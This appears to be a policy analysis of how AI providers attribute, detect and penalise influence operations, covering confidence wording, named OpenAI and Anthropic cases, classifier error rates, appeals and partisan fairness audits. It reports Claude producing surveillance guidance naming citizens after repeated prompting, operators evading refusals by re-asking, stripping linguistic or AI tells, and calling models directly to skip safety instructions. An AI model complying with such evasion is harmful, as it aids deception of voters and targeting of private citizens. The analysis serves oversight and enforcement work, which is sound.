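Some common attribution phrases don't correspond to a level on any scale. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes activity that came from Russia and "appeared consistent with an operation run by a marketing company". Strictly speaking, "consistent with" only means that nothing found so far rules the explanation out. Pamment and Smith similarly complain that "Kremlin-backed" leaves the extent of the government's involvement unclear.

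Smith and colleagues describe that involvement more precisely by adapting a ten-stage scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. In a "state-encouraged" operation, other people are in control but the government approves, and its officials may repeat the messages. A "state-shaped" operation also gets some support through informal contacts. In a "state-coordinated" one, the government organises and helps the outside group, often secretly. An operation is "state-ordered" only if the government commands the group, and proving this usually takes private records.

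A single "likely" can also hide several guesses, each depending on the one before. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that the operators are in a certain country. If they are, there is an 80% chance that they work for a certain company, and if they do, an 80% chance that the government ordered the campaign. The chance that all three are true is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

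A report should therefore give a separate confidence level for each finding. It could say, "These accounts used fake local personas. One team very likely ran them, and it was probably in Russia. We don't know who its client was."

### The "Data Center Bandwagon" report

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts that wrote comments and made images blaming AI data centres for higher American electricity bills. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in data centres, called the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The clues below come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), where PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.

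| Clue | What it suggests | What else could explain it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese | They read Chinese and were writing partly for foreigners | Singaporeans and many emigrants also use Simplified Chinese | Nothing, because the prompts are private |
| They used VPNs | They were hiding their location, as people in China must do to reach ChatGPT | A wish for privacy, or a location in another country | Nothing |
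| They posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants | They meant to deceive readers | Fiction or research, though this became much less plausible once the posts appeared on X | Any posts that are still online |
| They asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying | They shared an aim with the Chinese government | Nationalists acting on their own | Any insults that were posted |
| They uploaded work reports about building personas and avoiding detection | This was organised work, probably for an employer or client | A sales pitch, or an exaggerated report to a manager | Nothing, because OpenAI only summarises them |
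| They "likely" belonged to a private company that worked for provincial governments | A contractor ran the accounts | The company ran this campaign for another client, or to promote itself | Very little, because OpenAI names neither the company nor a province |

The language and the VPNs are weak evidence of location, even together. A Chinese speaker in Canada who cares about privacy would leave both clues. The work reports and the choice of targets make China much more plausible, and OpenAI may have account data that it can't publish. Its "likely" seems reasonable, but readers have to take most of the evidence on trust.

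The evidence of a violation is much stronger than the evidence of where the users were. They invented American and immigrant personas to mislead readers, and OpenAI matched their requests to posts on X. This would have justified the ban even if every user had been in the United States. OpenAI calls the accounts a "cluster", but it doesn't say how many there were or how it linked them, so outsiders can't judge whether they shared an operator.

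The finding about who directed the campaign is the weakest. In its report, OpenAI uses a single "likely" for three claims: that the users belonged to a social media team, that the team worked at a private Chinese company, and that the company served provincial governments. It doesn't say which evidence supports which claim. Even if all three are true, a provincial government may not have ordered these posts. A Chinese province has no obvious interest in how an American grid operator buys electricity capacity, so the company may have had another client for this work.

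OpenAI was right not to name a company on this evidence, but it was less careful in the report's headings. In the text, it writes that the accounts "likely" originated in China. It omits "likely" in the line that introduces the case, calling them "a PRC-origin network", and busy readers may see only that line.

OpenAI disclosed more of its evidence for a shared operator in another case from the same report. It found X accounts falsely claiming that their ChatGPT data had been stolen, and concluded that they were probably part of a network behind cartoons attacking American tariffs. Accounts making the false claims had reposted material from the tariff group, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same stranger's post within hours of each other. The quoting accounts were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. But when one account in the tariff group shared images with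 a known Chinese operation, OpenAI called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". It was sensible to treat the shared images as weaker evidence, since anyone can copy an image.

### Language, nationality and the Burke Institute

OpenAI judged that the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute "very likely" came from Russia. The users wrote in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. An article on the institute's website also called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that software had probably translated the article from a Slavic original.

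That is good evidence of the article's original language but weak evidence of anyone's nationality. The institute claimed to be in Israel, where many people speak Russian. The instruction to hide Russian clues is stronger evidence because it shows the users had something to conceal. It still doesn't prove that they were in Russia, let alone that the Russian state employed them.

Brandt points out that AI also lets operators write in several languages without the errors that used to expose them. The volume and polish of a campaign are now weaker evidence of who is behind it. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible for a cyberattack, and the same is probably true of influence operations now that one person can produce as much text as a newsroom.

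A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI said it couldn't determine how they were related to the institute or to the users in Russia. OpenAI was right not to name them, because they might have helped run the operation or might have believed they had joined a real research body.

The institute rejected the claim that it wasn't a legitimate think tank, and argued that third parties using its name or publications "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation". That is true, since a Russian operator could promote an institute without its consent, but it doesn't explain the institute's own website. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that one listed author didn't know the site was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the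 institute was founded. Brandt adds that UNICEF denied being a partner, and that the institute names no founder or leader.

Outsiders could therefore confirm much of the deception without OpenAI's help. They had far less evidence about Russian control, although Meta disrupted related activity after reviewing information OpenAI had shared. Naming the institute was justified because its site was still online and readers could check the false claims.

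### Unwitting staff and operators' boasts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian operation in Latin America "Dark Clark". Its front, the Social Research Center, said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators appear to have controlled it through an invented person called Mia Clark.

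Antoniuk reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by its unwitting local employees. A careless report could have ruined their reputations by listing them as members of a Russian network. An investigator who finds a name on a fake organisation's payroll should treat that person as a possible victim until there is evidence that they knew about the operation.

OpenAI didn't attribute Dark Clark to a specific group. It said only that the evidence suggested connections to Politology, the organisation that Anthropic linked to the radio scripts in the Central African Republic. But the summary of Alexander Dubrovsky's article for the Russian-language broadcaster Radio Svoboda, *The Kremlin's “Dark Clark”*, states without that caution that Russia's special services were responsible.

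The Dark Clark operators' reports to their unknown superior are good evidence of their aims but poor evidence of their results, since people reporting to a boss or client have a strong incentive to exaggerate. A few of the fakes did spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, which independently confirm that the claims circulated, but not how many people believed them.

Anthropic had no such confirmation for the Malaysian platform built by a Turkish company. The dashboard credited the platform with figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but these came from the operators' own software, which they also used to sell the service. Anthropic said it couldn't verify them. A provider that repeats such figures without this warning helps the operators advertise.

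### Beneficiaries and sponsors

One person in Bangladesh's Gaibandha District ran the fake-news operation that supported the Awami League. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time from Claude. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Requests in the same unusual format are good evidence that accounts share an operator, even when there are 29 accounts.

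Anthropic had enough evidence to ban every account and publish the case. All of the content favoured the Awami League, but Anthropic had no proof that the party was involved. The operator might have been an enthusiast, someone hoping to earn money from livestreams, or a contractor for a local politician. Accusing the party would have given its opponents a powerful argument against it based only on a guess.

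Asking who benefits can also point to more than one suspect. Some of the Bangladeshi stories suited India's interests as well, and Anthropic found no evidence of state direction or funding. Similarly, LKM's fake news sites ran 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically supported its government, but Anthropic found no sign that any government had directed them. Asking who benefits is a good way to decide where to look next, but it is not a substitute for investigating.

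### Citizens who hold the same view

Many Americans worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills, and the Bandwagon accounts did not create that worry. Some of the posts linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices and demand from data centres. OpenAI acknowledged that the campaign exploited existing concerns, and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

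Such a report can still harm people who share the concern. A company that wants to build a data centre could cite the report to suggest that local opponents are repeating Chinese propaganda. They can't easily defend themselves, because nobody can prove that they formed an opinion on their own.

Pamment and Smith describe a Facebook group that a hostile operator created to promote a demonstration. Facebook removed the group in 2018, after hundreds of genuine supporters had signed up. They argue that the operator could hardly count as the cause of the issue. The supporters had their own reasons to protest, and the fake organiser didn't make those reasons false.

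A provider can reduce this harm by describing the accounts' conduct before their opinions. In the Bandwagon case, it could say that the operators invented American identities, that many real Americans share the concern about electricity prices, and that the campaign had little reach. It should also publish how many accounts and posts it found, so readers can compare the size of the operation with that of the real debate. Most importantly, it should never use a citizen's agreement with a foreign government as evidence that the citizen works for one.

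## Detecting violations and choosing penalties

An AI provider can respond to a request for fifty posts in the names of invented citizens at several points. The model may refuse it. If the model complies, an automated classifier may flag the account, and a human investigator may then close it. The later steps use more evidence but take longer, and by then the posts may already be online.

### What models refuse

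Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reports how two Claude models handled 600 election requests. Half of the requests were harmful, such as attempts to obtain election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which means about one mistake. (OpenAI couldn't use the same test unchanged, because it forbids much of the campaign material that Anthropic allows.)

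The models did worse in simulated conversations that built up an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Those figures are less reassuring if the operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an operator who tried ten times would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94^10). With Sonnet's 10%, the chance would be 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance could be lower if the model refuses every version of a bad plan, or higher if the operator learns from each refusal.

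Repeated prompting has overcome a refusal by Claude. In a surveillance case, a user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese security bodies asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no other safeguard intervened.

Anthropic also tested, for the first time, whether a model could plan and run a whole influence operation without human prompting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the test, which used a simulated social media platform where the model faced moderators and opposition from other users. One of the two scenarios was an astroturfing campaign to discourage voting. With their usual training and safeguards, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. Without that training and those safeguards,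 only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

By September, that test had become too easy to be very informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of one model with different safeguards) reports that a variant without safety training scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. A high score doesn't show that the model could persuade real voters, but the test can no longer do much to rule that out.

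The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. This matters for political messages because an honest union and an astroturfer may differ only in whether the named people have agreed. If a model just accepts an operator's claim that fifty residents have approved their posts, asking about consent achieves little.

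Test results also depend on where people use the model. In a multi-turn election test that Anthropic introduced with Opus 5 in July, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved results further across its wider tests of harmful requests. But the Bangladeshi fake-news operator's script called Claude directly, as a software developer would, so it probably bypassed those instructions.

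The biggest gap in these tests is that Anthropic had to sort the 600 requests into harmful and legitimate ones beforehand, while many real requests can't be sorted from their text alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or creating a website. A model can pass every test and still translate an article for a fake newspaper, because nothing in the article shows that the newspaper is fake.

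### Flags and false positives

Classifiers can look for signs of abuse that a model misses or doesn't act on. Anthropic says its classifiers and its threat intelligence team let it concentrate on real misuse without hindering millions of ordinary conversations. Its election post doesn't give the number of violations the classifiers catch or the number of honest users they flag, and both are needed to judge that claim.

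Suppose 100,000 accounts produce political text in bulk, and 200 of them belong to covert operations. A classifier catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 180 covert accounts and 998 others. Human reviewers then uphold 90% of the correct flags and clear 95% of the wrong ones, which leaves 162 covert accounts and about 50 others. These numbers are invented, but a classifier's wrong flags typically outnumber its correct ones when the target is rare.

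| Stage | Covert operators | Legitimate users | Operators' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts producing bulk political text | 200 | 99,800 | 0.2% |
| Accounts the classifier flags | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| Accounts the reviewers uphold as violations | 162 | about 50 | 76% |

About 85% of the classifier's flags are wrong, even though it flags only a small share of legitimate users, because legitimate users outnumber operators 499 to 1. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would shut out 998 legitimate customers to stop 180 operators.

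Human review removes about 950 of the 998 false positives and wrongly clears only 18 of the operators. At half an hour per account, the 1,178 flags would take one person about 15 working weeks, which a large AI company can easily staff. Even so, nearly one in four of the resulting bans would be of legitimate users, and 38 of the 200 operators would remain.

The results also depend on how common operators are, which no provider knows. If there were only 20 among the 100,000 accounts, the same classifier and reviewers would uphold about 16 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so about three-quarters of the bans would be mistakes. Honest political writing probably surges before an election. Unless covert operations grow just as fast, a larger share of bans will be mistaken at the time when mistaken bans do the most damage.

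A classifier would need to be far more precise before a provider could let it ban people by itself. For nine out of ten automatic bans to be right in the first example, it could wrongly flag only 20 of the 99,800 legitimate users, or 0.02%. Some narrow signals might be that precise, such as the exact prompt template of a known operation. A general signal such as "large amounts of political text" almost certainly isn't, but it can still justify steps that are easy to reverse, such as asking the user a question or queuing the account for review.

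### What investigators add

Investigators can connect requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. In the Russian "Stop News" operation, users typically pasted in a long Russian text, asked ChatGPT to turn it into a video script and translate the script into French, then requested hashtags and a search-optimised description. A language teacher might make any of these requests, but OpenAI found the results on channels connected to websites that posed as African and British news outlets.

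Anthropic's nine influence cases from September 2026 show how much a provider still relies on people, some of them outside the company. Anthropic credits its own investigations for five of the cases and its "internal detections" for two. The other two began with tips, one from OpenAI about the Kenyan operator and one about the radio operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. These categories may overlap, since a classifier could have prompted some of the investigations. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary violations.

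Investigation intrudes on users' privacy, because someone has to read political conversations that they thought were private. OpenAI says only that it monitors "with privacy safeguards in place". A reasonable safeguard would be to show the reviewer only the flagged conversation at first, and the rest of the account only if that conversation supports the suspicion. In the example above, this would keep most of the 998 legitimate users' other conversations private.

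### OpenAI's campaign ban in practice

American campaigns are paying for ChatGPT despite OpenAI's ban on campaigning. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported buying an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 election cycle, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700.

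Campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal work, so paying OpenAI isn't a violation. Only two of the candidates said in their filings that they had used ChatGPT for advertising. If OpenAI searched these filings for violations, it would mainly catch campaigns that had disclosed what they did. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, advertisements and scripts, but that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'"

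The Post also tested ChatGPT. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. In early September, it refused the same prompt. It was less consistent about emails, writing one that asked for donations to a specific candidate and then refusing an identical request later the same day.

OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards between the summer and September, which could explain the first change. The same-day reversal more likely came from ordinary variation in a model's answers, and a campaign can overcome that kind of refusal by asking again.

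One of the refusals also misdescribed the rule. ChatGPT said it couldn't write fundraising messages aimed at a group such as mothers, but offered to help with "general campaign fundraising language". OpenAI's help page forbids mass campaign texts and emails whether or not they target a particular group, so the offer seems to invite a different violation.

The problem was already evident in August 2023, when ChatGPT immediately answered the Post's request for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Mozilla Foundation researchers later used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to make personalised campaign advertisements in about five minutes.

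These tests weaken the best argument for banning campaigning, which is that a provider can enforce the ban without knowing what the user intends. ChatGPT can easily recognise a campaign email, but the rule covers *scaled* messaging, and a request for one email looks the same whether the user will send it to one donor or a million. A classifier that counts messages would miss a single email sent to a million people, while a model that refuses every campaign email would also refuse a personal note to a neighbour.

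Uneven enforcement is also unfair to campaigns that follow the policy and write their own emails, because less careful campaigns keep asking ChatGPT until it writes theirs. Wilson also questions the rule's logic, since it lets a campaign use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy.

### Matching the penalty to the evidence

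OpenAI says its penalties include "restricting or terminating access". Anthropic banned the accounts in all nine of its September influence cases. Those were serious operations. A policy also needs milder penalties for users who misunderstood a rule.

| Penalty | When it makes sense | What happens if the provider is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One request asks for something the policy forbids | The user loses an answer and can explain or try another model |
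| Warning | A campaign volunteer uses ChatGPT for a newsletter, or another user breaks a rule that is easy to misread | The user may avoid permitted work |
| Suspension | Several signs point to deception, but an innocent explanation is still plausible | A campaign may lose its most important week |
| Account ban | The user clearly planned to deceive an audience | The user loses the service and perhaps stored work |
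| Ban on a whole organisation | Managers directed the deception, or several employees took part | Innocent colleagues and clients lose access too |

A warning is a poor penalty for a covert network because it gives the operators time to delete evidence and change their methods. Warnings suit most violations of OpenAI's campaign ban much better. For example, OpenAI's guidance on translation is contradictory, so banning a volunteer who asked ChatGPT to translate a leaflet would punish them for OpenAI's unclear drafting.

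Bans on whole organisations need particular care because some organisations run influence operations alongside their normal business. Advertising or marketing firms did this in two of Anthropic's cases. Suppose one employee of a 200-person agency asks a model to write posts in the voices of invented residents. The provider could ban that employee and ask the agency who commissioned the work. If the director gave the instructions, or if a second employee continued the project, a ban on the agency would be justified.

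It isn't always clear what a published ban covered. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic says it removed "the organization behind" the activity, but also that it hasn't identified the exact organisation responsible. The first "organization" probably means the customer account, which can include several users, rather than a company or political party. A reader could easily think Anthropic had banned the sponsor.

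The companies' threat reports can't show how accurate their bans are. OpenAI's October 2025 report counts more than 40 networks since February 2024, but these include scams and hacking as well as influence operations, and a network can contain any number of accounts. Anthropic often gives the number of accounts in a case, from one to 29 (in Bangladesh), but it selects cases because they are interesting. To judge how well a company enforces a political rule, outsiders would need to know how many accounts it flagged, warned and banned under that rule, and how many bans it later reversed.

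### Notice and appeal

A banned user needs to know which rule they broke and what they did to break it. An honest campaign can't answer "You violated our policies," but if it is told "You asked for comments from 40 invented residents," it can reply that the residents were characters in a training exercise or real people who had agreed.

The usual objection to detailed notices is that they teach operators how to avoid detection. This is a good reason to withhold the signal that exposed them, such as a shared payment card, but a weak reason to withhold a description of the conduct, since operators already know what they asked for. A provider can also delay the notice for a few days while it saves evidence and finds related accounts.

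Neither company's 2026 election post explains how a user can appeal. OpenAI mentions "clear review processes" without describing them. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal, and during a campaign the review should be fast. If a candidate loses access ten days before the vote and the appeal takes two weeks, the decision will come after the election.

Appeals also give a misleading picture of how many mistakes a provider makes. In the earlier example, the reviewers upheld flags against 162 operators and about 50 legitimate users. Suppose 49 of the operators and 30 of the legitimate users appeal, and the provider reinstates 24 of the legitimate users and none of the operators. About 26 legitimate users would still be banned, most of them because they never appealed. Yet the provider could report that about 70% of appeals had failed, which sounds as though most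 bans were right. To find the mistakes that nobody appealed, it would have to recheck a random sample of uncontested bans.

Most appeals in this example come from operators, so reviewers will hear a lot of false stories and may stop believing the true ones. Asking for checkable evidence helps, because a real residents' group can put the reviewer in touch with a few of the people it named, while an operator would have to recruit people to play them.

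### Sharing evidence with other companies

After OpenAI's tip about Kenya, Anthropic ran its own investigation instead of copying OpenAI's decision. This was sensible, because a company that bans people only because another company did also copies that company's mistakes. If three companies shared the list of 212 banned users without checking it, the 50 legitimate users on it would lose access to all three.

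Public reports can also help companies link operations across providers. In 2025, OpenAI used one of Anthropic's reports to connect an operation on Claude with the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The operator had changed providers, and neither company could have seen the whole history alone.

The most useful information for companies to share is often already public, such as website addresses and social media handles. Anthropic published a sample of the fake news sites in the French agency LKM's network, along with a technical identifier that tied about 70 of the sites to one hosting account. Other companies can search for that identifier without seeing anybody's conversations. A company that reverses a ban should also tell the others, so that they don't keep suspecting someone who was banned by mistake.

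OpenAI has started adding SynthID, an invisible watermark, to images and is previewing a public tool that checks for it. A platform that finds the watermark on a supposed news photograph learns that OpenAI's tools made the image. The watermark doesn't show whether anyone used the image to deceive, and it doesn't help with text, which makes up most of the operations described here.

### Operators who come back

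A ban often changes how an operation works without ending it. OpenAI exposed the Russian operation Stop News in October 2024 and reported a year later that it had banned more accounts from the operation. The operators still posed as the same news outlets, but they now used ChatGPT to make fewer images and more video scripts. They also had it write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators, though OpenAI couldn't confirm which generators they used.

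Other operators keep using their remaining accounts. After OpenAI banned a network that probably originated in China and had attacked President Marcos of the Philippines, the news site Philstar found that part of it was still posting on X. Some operators also learn to remove the signs that investigators look for. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers associate with AI. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts and has built detections around the operation's habits. A crude detector that looked for batches of 15 headlines would miss a request for 14.

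It is hard to tell how much the ban on Stop News achieved. VIGINUM, a French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports, which suggests that exposure changed the operators' behaviour. The later campaign had a small audience, but that doesn't prove the ban worked, because the first campaign may not have had much of an audience either. OpenAI had originally rated Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, partly because British websites seemed to be its partners. Researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to put their material on those sites.

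A ban on deception is worth having even though determined operators can get round it. It provides a basis for the model's refusals and for the provider to close accounts, and the resulting investigations can help other companies and the public recognise an operation. It also does little harm to honest users, as long as human reviewers check flags before the provider bans anyone. An operator who moves to an open-weight model escapes the provider's penalties, but others can still find the fake accounts and websites.

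The case for OpenAI's ban on campaigning is weaker, because evasion removes much of the ban's benefit while honest campaigns still can't use ChatGPT for this work. OpenAI could narrow the ban to uses it is more likely to detect, such as public campaign chatbots and software that sends messages automatically. Campaigns could then write newsletters with ChatGPT, and its willingness to help wouldn't vary with the time of day.

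## Checking that enforcement treats political sides alike

Suppose one party wants to cap electricity prices and its rival opposes the cap. During the campaign, a provider closes 135 accounts that support the cap and 45 that oppose it. The cap's supporters accuse the provider of bias, and the provider replies that it applied one rule to everyone. The totals can't settle this dispute, partly because the supporters and the provider mean different things by equal treatment.

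Equal treatment could mean applying the same rule to both parties, which a reviewer can check by swapping the party names in a request and seeing whether the decision changes. It could also mean equal error rates, so that honest users on either side run the same risk of a wrongful ban and fake accounts on either side have the same chance of escaping detection. Or it could mean banning the same number of accounts on each side.

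Equal penalties are the easiest to check, but they make a poor goal. If one party's consultants run three times as many fake accounts as the other party's, the provider could equalise the bans only by sparing some of those accounts or by banning innocent people on the other side. The same rule for everyone is necessary but not enough, because reviewers can enforce a neutral rule unevenly. Equal error rates come closest to what most people want from a fair referee, but measuring them requires knowing who really broke the rule.

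### Unequal suspensions on Twitter

Twitter's suspensions after the 2020 US presidential election are the best-studied example of unequal penalties. Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang and colleagues examined them in a 2024 *Nature* paper, which MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises. They sampled 9,000 users who had posted about the election in October 2020, half using #Trump2020 and half using #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

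The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the other group, so a policy against misinformation could have produced a large gap in enforcement even if Twitter ignored users' politics.

This explanation depends on who decides which sites are low quality. Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected its readers to raise this objection. Mosleh and colleagues had eight professional fact-checkers rate 60 news sites, then repeated the analysis with ratings from ordinary people. That panel had 970 members, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to Libertarian Guide's *Can Differences in ‘Misinformation’ Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The panel rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail as relatively trustworthy, along with The New York Times, so it wasn't simply marking down conservative outlets. The result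 also held with ratings from Republicans alone, according to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*.

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used X's Community Notes instead of expert judgements. A note appears on a post only when users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. These notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, even though Republicans weren't meaningfully overrepresented among X's users.

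These results make it hard to treat the gap in suspensions as proof of bias, but they don't prove that Twitter was fair. Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge that some bias could still have existed. Linking to a low-quality news site usually wasn't an offence in itself, and a tendency to share such links doesn't show why Twitter suspended a particular account. The Hill also reports that the pro-Trump accounts were more likely to be bots, which could explain some suspensions even if those accounts shared no misinformation.

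The direction of the gap may not carry over to AI providers either. Sharing a dubious article takes one click, but running fifty fake personas takes planning and usually money, so the party whose supporters share more misinformation may not be the one whose consultants run more fake accounts. David Rand, one of the researchers, said the basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and received more suspensions.

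### Bias that totals can't reveal

The provider that banned 135 accounts supporting the cap and 45 opposing it might be fair. Suppose each side has 50,000 accounts, and 0.3% of the supporting accounts break the rule, compared with 0.1% of the opposing ones. That makes 150 violators among supporters and 50 among opponents. A reviewer who catches 90% of the violators in each group, and never bans an innocent user, would ban 135 supporters and 45 opponents.

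A biased reviewer can produce exactly the same totals in at least two ways.

| What happened | Violators (for / against the cap) | Violators banned | Innocent users banned | Total bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the cap broke the rule more often, and the reviewer was fair | 150 / 50 | 135 / 45 | 0 / 0 | 135 / 45 |
| Both sides broke it equally often, but the reviewer overlooked most violations by opponents | 150 / 150 | 135 / 45 | 0 / 0 | 135 / 45 |
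| Both sides broke it equally often, and the reviewer overlooked some opponents and banned innocent supporters | 100 / 100 | 90 / 45 | 45 / 0 | 135 / 45 |

An auditor who rechecked a random sample of bans would catch the reviewer who banned innocent people, since a third of that reviewer's bans on supporters were wrong. The same check would miss the reviewer who only overlooked one side's violations, because all of that reviewer's bans were correct. To catch the second reviewer, the auditor has to look for violators who are still active.

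A random sample of active accounts is a poor way to find violators that a reviewer missed. If almost 50,000 accounts are open and the reviewer has overlooked 105 violators who oppose the cap, a sample of 1,000 would contain about two of them. It is much more efficient to recheck the accounts that a classifier flagged and a reviewer then cleared. The second reviewer shouldn't know which party the account supports, although hiding this may mean replacing names and slogans. To find violators that the classifier never flagged, the auditor needs test accounts or evidence from outside researchers.

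Equal error rates can also mean more than one thing. Suppose the fair reviewer wrongly bans 0.1% of innocent users on each side, or about 50 people per side. The reviewer then bans 135 supporters correctly and 50 by mistake, and 45 opponents correctly and 50 by mistake. Innocent users on both sides ran the same risk of being banned, but 27% of the bans on supporters were wrong, compared with 53% of those on opponents.

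The opponents could point to that 53% as evidence of bias, although the reviewer treated everyone identically. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved more generally that when two groups break a rule at different rates, an imperfect decision-maker usually can't equalise every reasonable measure of error at once. A provider should therefore publish both the share of innocent users it bans and the share of its bans that are mistakes, so that it can't choose only the more flattering figure.

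To calculate any of these rates by party, a provider must know which side each account is on, and most users never say. Guessing every customer's politics would create a sensitive database that many people would rightly object to. It is safer to label only the political text in the cases under review, after the enforcement decision, and delete each label once the auditor has counted it.

### Who appears in the published cases

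Outsiders can't calculate error rates for OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can see which operations the companies choose to publish. The table below covers 18 cases from 2026, nine from OpenAI's reports of February, June, August and October and nine from Anthropic's September report. The table also lists some of OpenAI's earlier cases, starting in 2024.

| Operators' origin | 2026 cases | Earlier examples | Audience | Side the content took |
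|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6 | "Stop News"; posts about Germany's 2025 election | Mostly foreign | Russian government |
| China | 3 | Articles in Latin American news outlets; attacks on the Philippine president | Mostly foreign | Chinese government |
| Iran | 2 | Posts about the 2024 US election | Foreign and domestic | Iranian government |
| Iranian exiles | 1 | – | Iranians at home and abroad | Opposition |
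| United Arab Emirates | 1 | – | Foreign | UAE government |
| Kenya, Rwanda, the Philippines | 1 (Kenya) | Rwanda; the Philippines | Domestic | Government in office |
| Bangladesh | 1 | – | Domestic | Opposition |
| Firms in France and Turkey | 2 | An Israeli operation; a firm with offices in Ghana and the UAE | Mostly foreign | Varied, though the Turkish platform supported Malaysia's prime minister |
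| Several countries | 1 (the alleged cult leader) | – | Argentina | No party |

The German example comes from Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops*. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the Israeli operation also targeted elections in India.

Twelve of the 18 cases from 2026 appeared to serve the Russian, Chinese, Iranian or Emirati government. The Kenyan tweets and the Malaysian platform favoured the government in office. Only two cases, the Bangladeshi fake news and the Iranian exile network, clearly supported an opposition.

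No American party, campaign or domestic advocacy group appears as the operator in any of these cases, including the earlier examples, though Americans do appear as an audience. One Chinese network told ChatGPT to draw cartoons that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping, and the French agency LKM aimed some of its fake news sites at the United States. Anthropic never learned who LKM's clients were, so it can't rule out an American one.

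Americans may also use AI for influence operations. Clemson University researchers, not an AI provider, found fake pro-Trump accounts that used OpenAI's models at first and were possibly the work of a domestic campaign.

Which cases reach the public depends partly on where tips come from. OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found its Kenyan and Central African cases through outsiders. Tips reflect what the organisations sending them track, such as Russian mercenaries. A company with more investigators who read Russian or Chinese will also notice more cases in those languages.

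The bans on whole countries probably add to the imbalance. A user in Russia, China or Iran who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN has already broken the rules. That gives investigators a reason to look at the account before they read any political text, a reason they don't have with an American consultant who pays with a company card.

The companies then decide what to publish. Anthropic says it chose its cases as the "most notable and novel", which would exclude a routine batch of fake comments for a city council race. Companies don't choose by reach alone. OpenAI rated its two October operations at four and five out of six (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*), but it had also reported on a tariff campaign rated at one, which included false claims about OpenAI itself. Naming an American party would also carry far more legal and political risk than naming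 a Russian front organisation.

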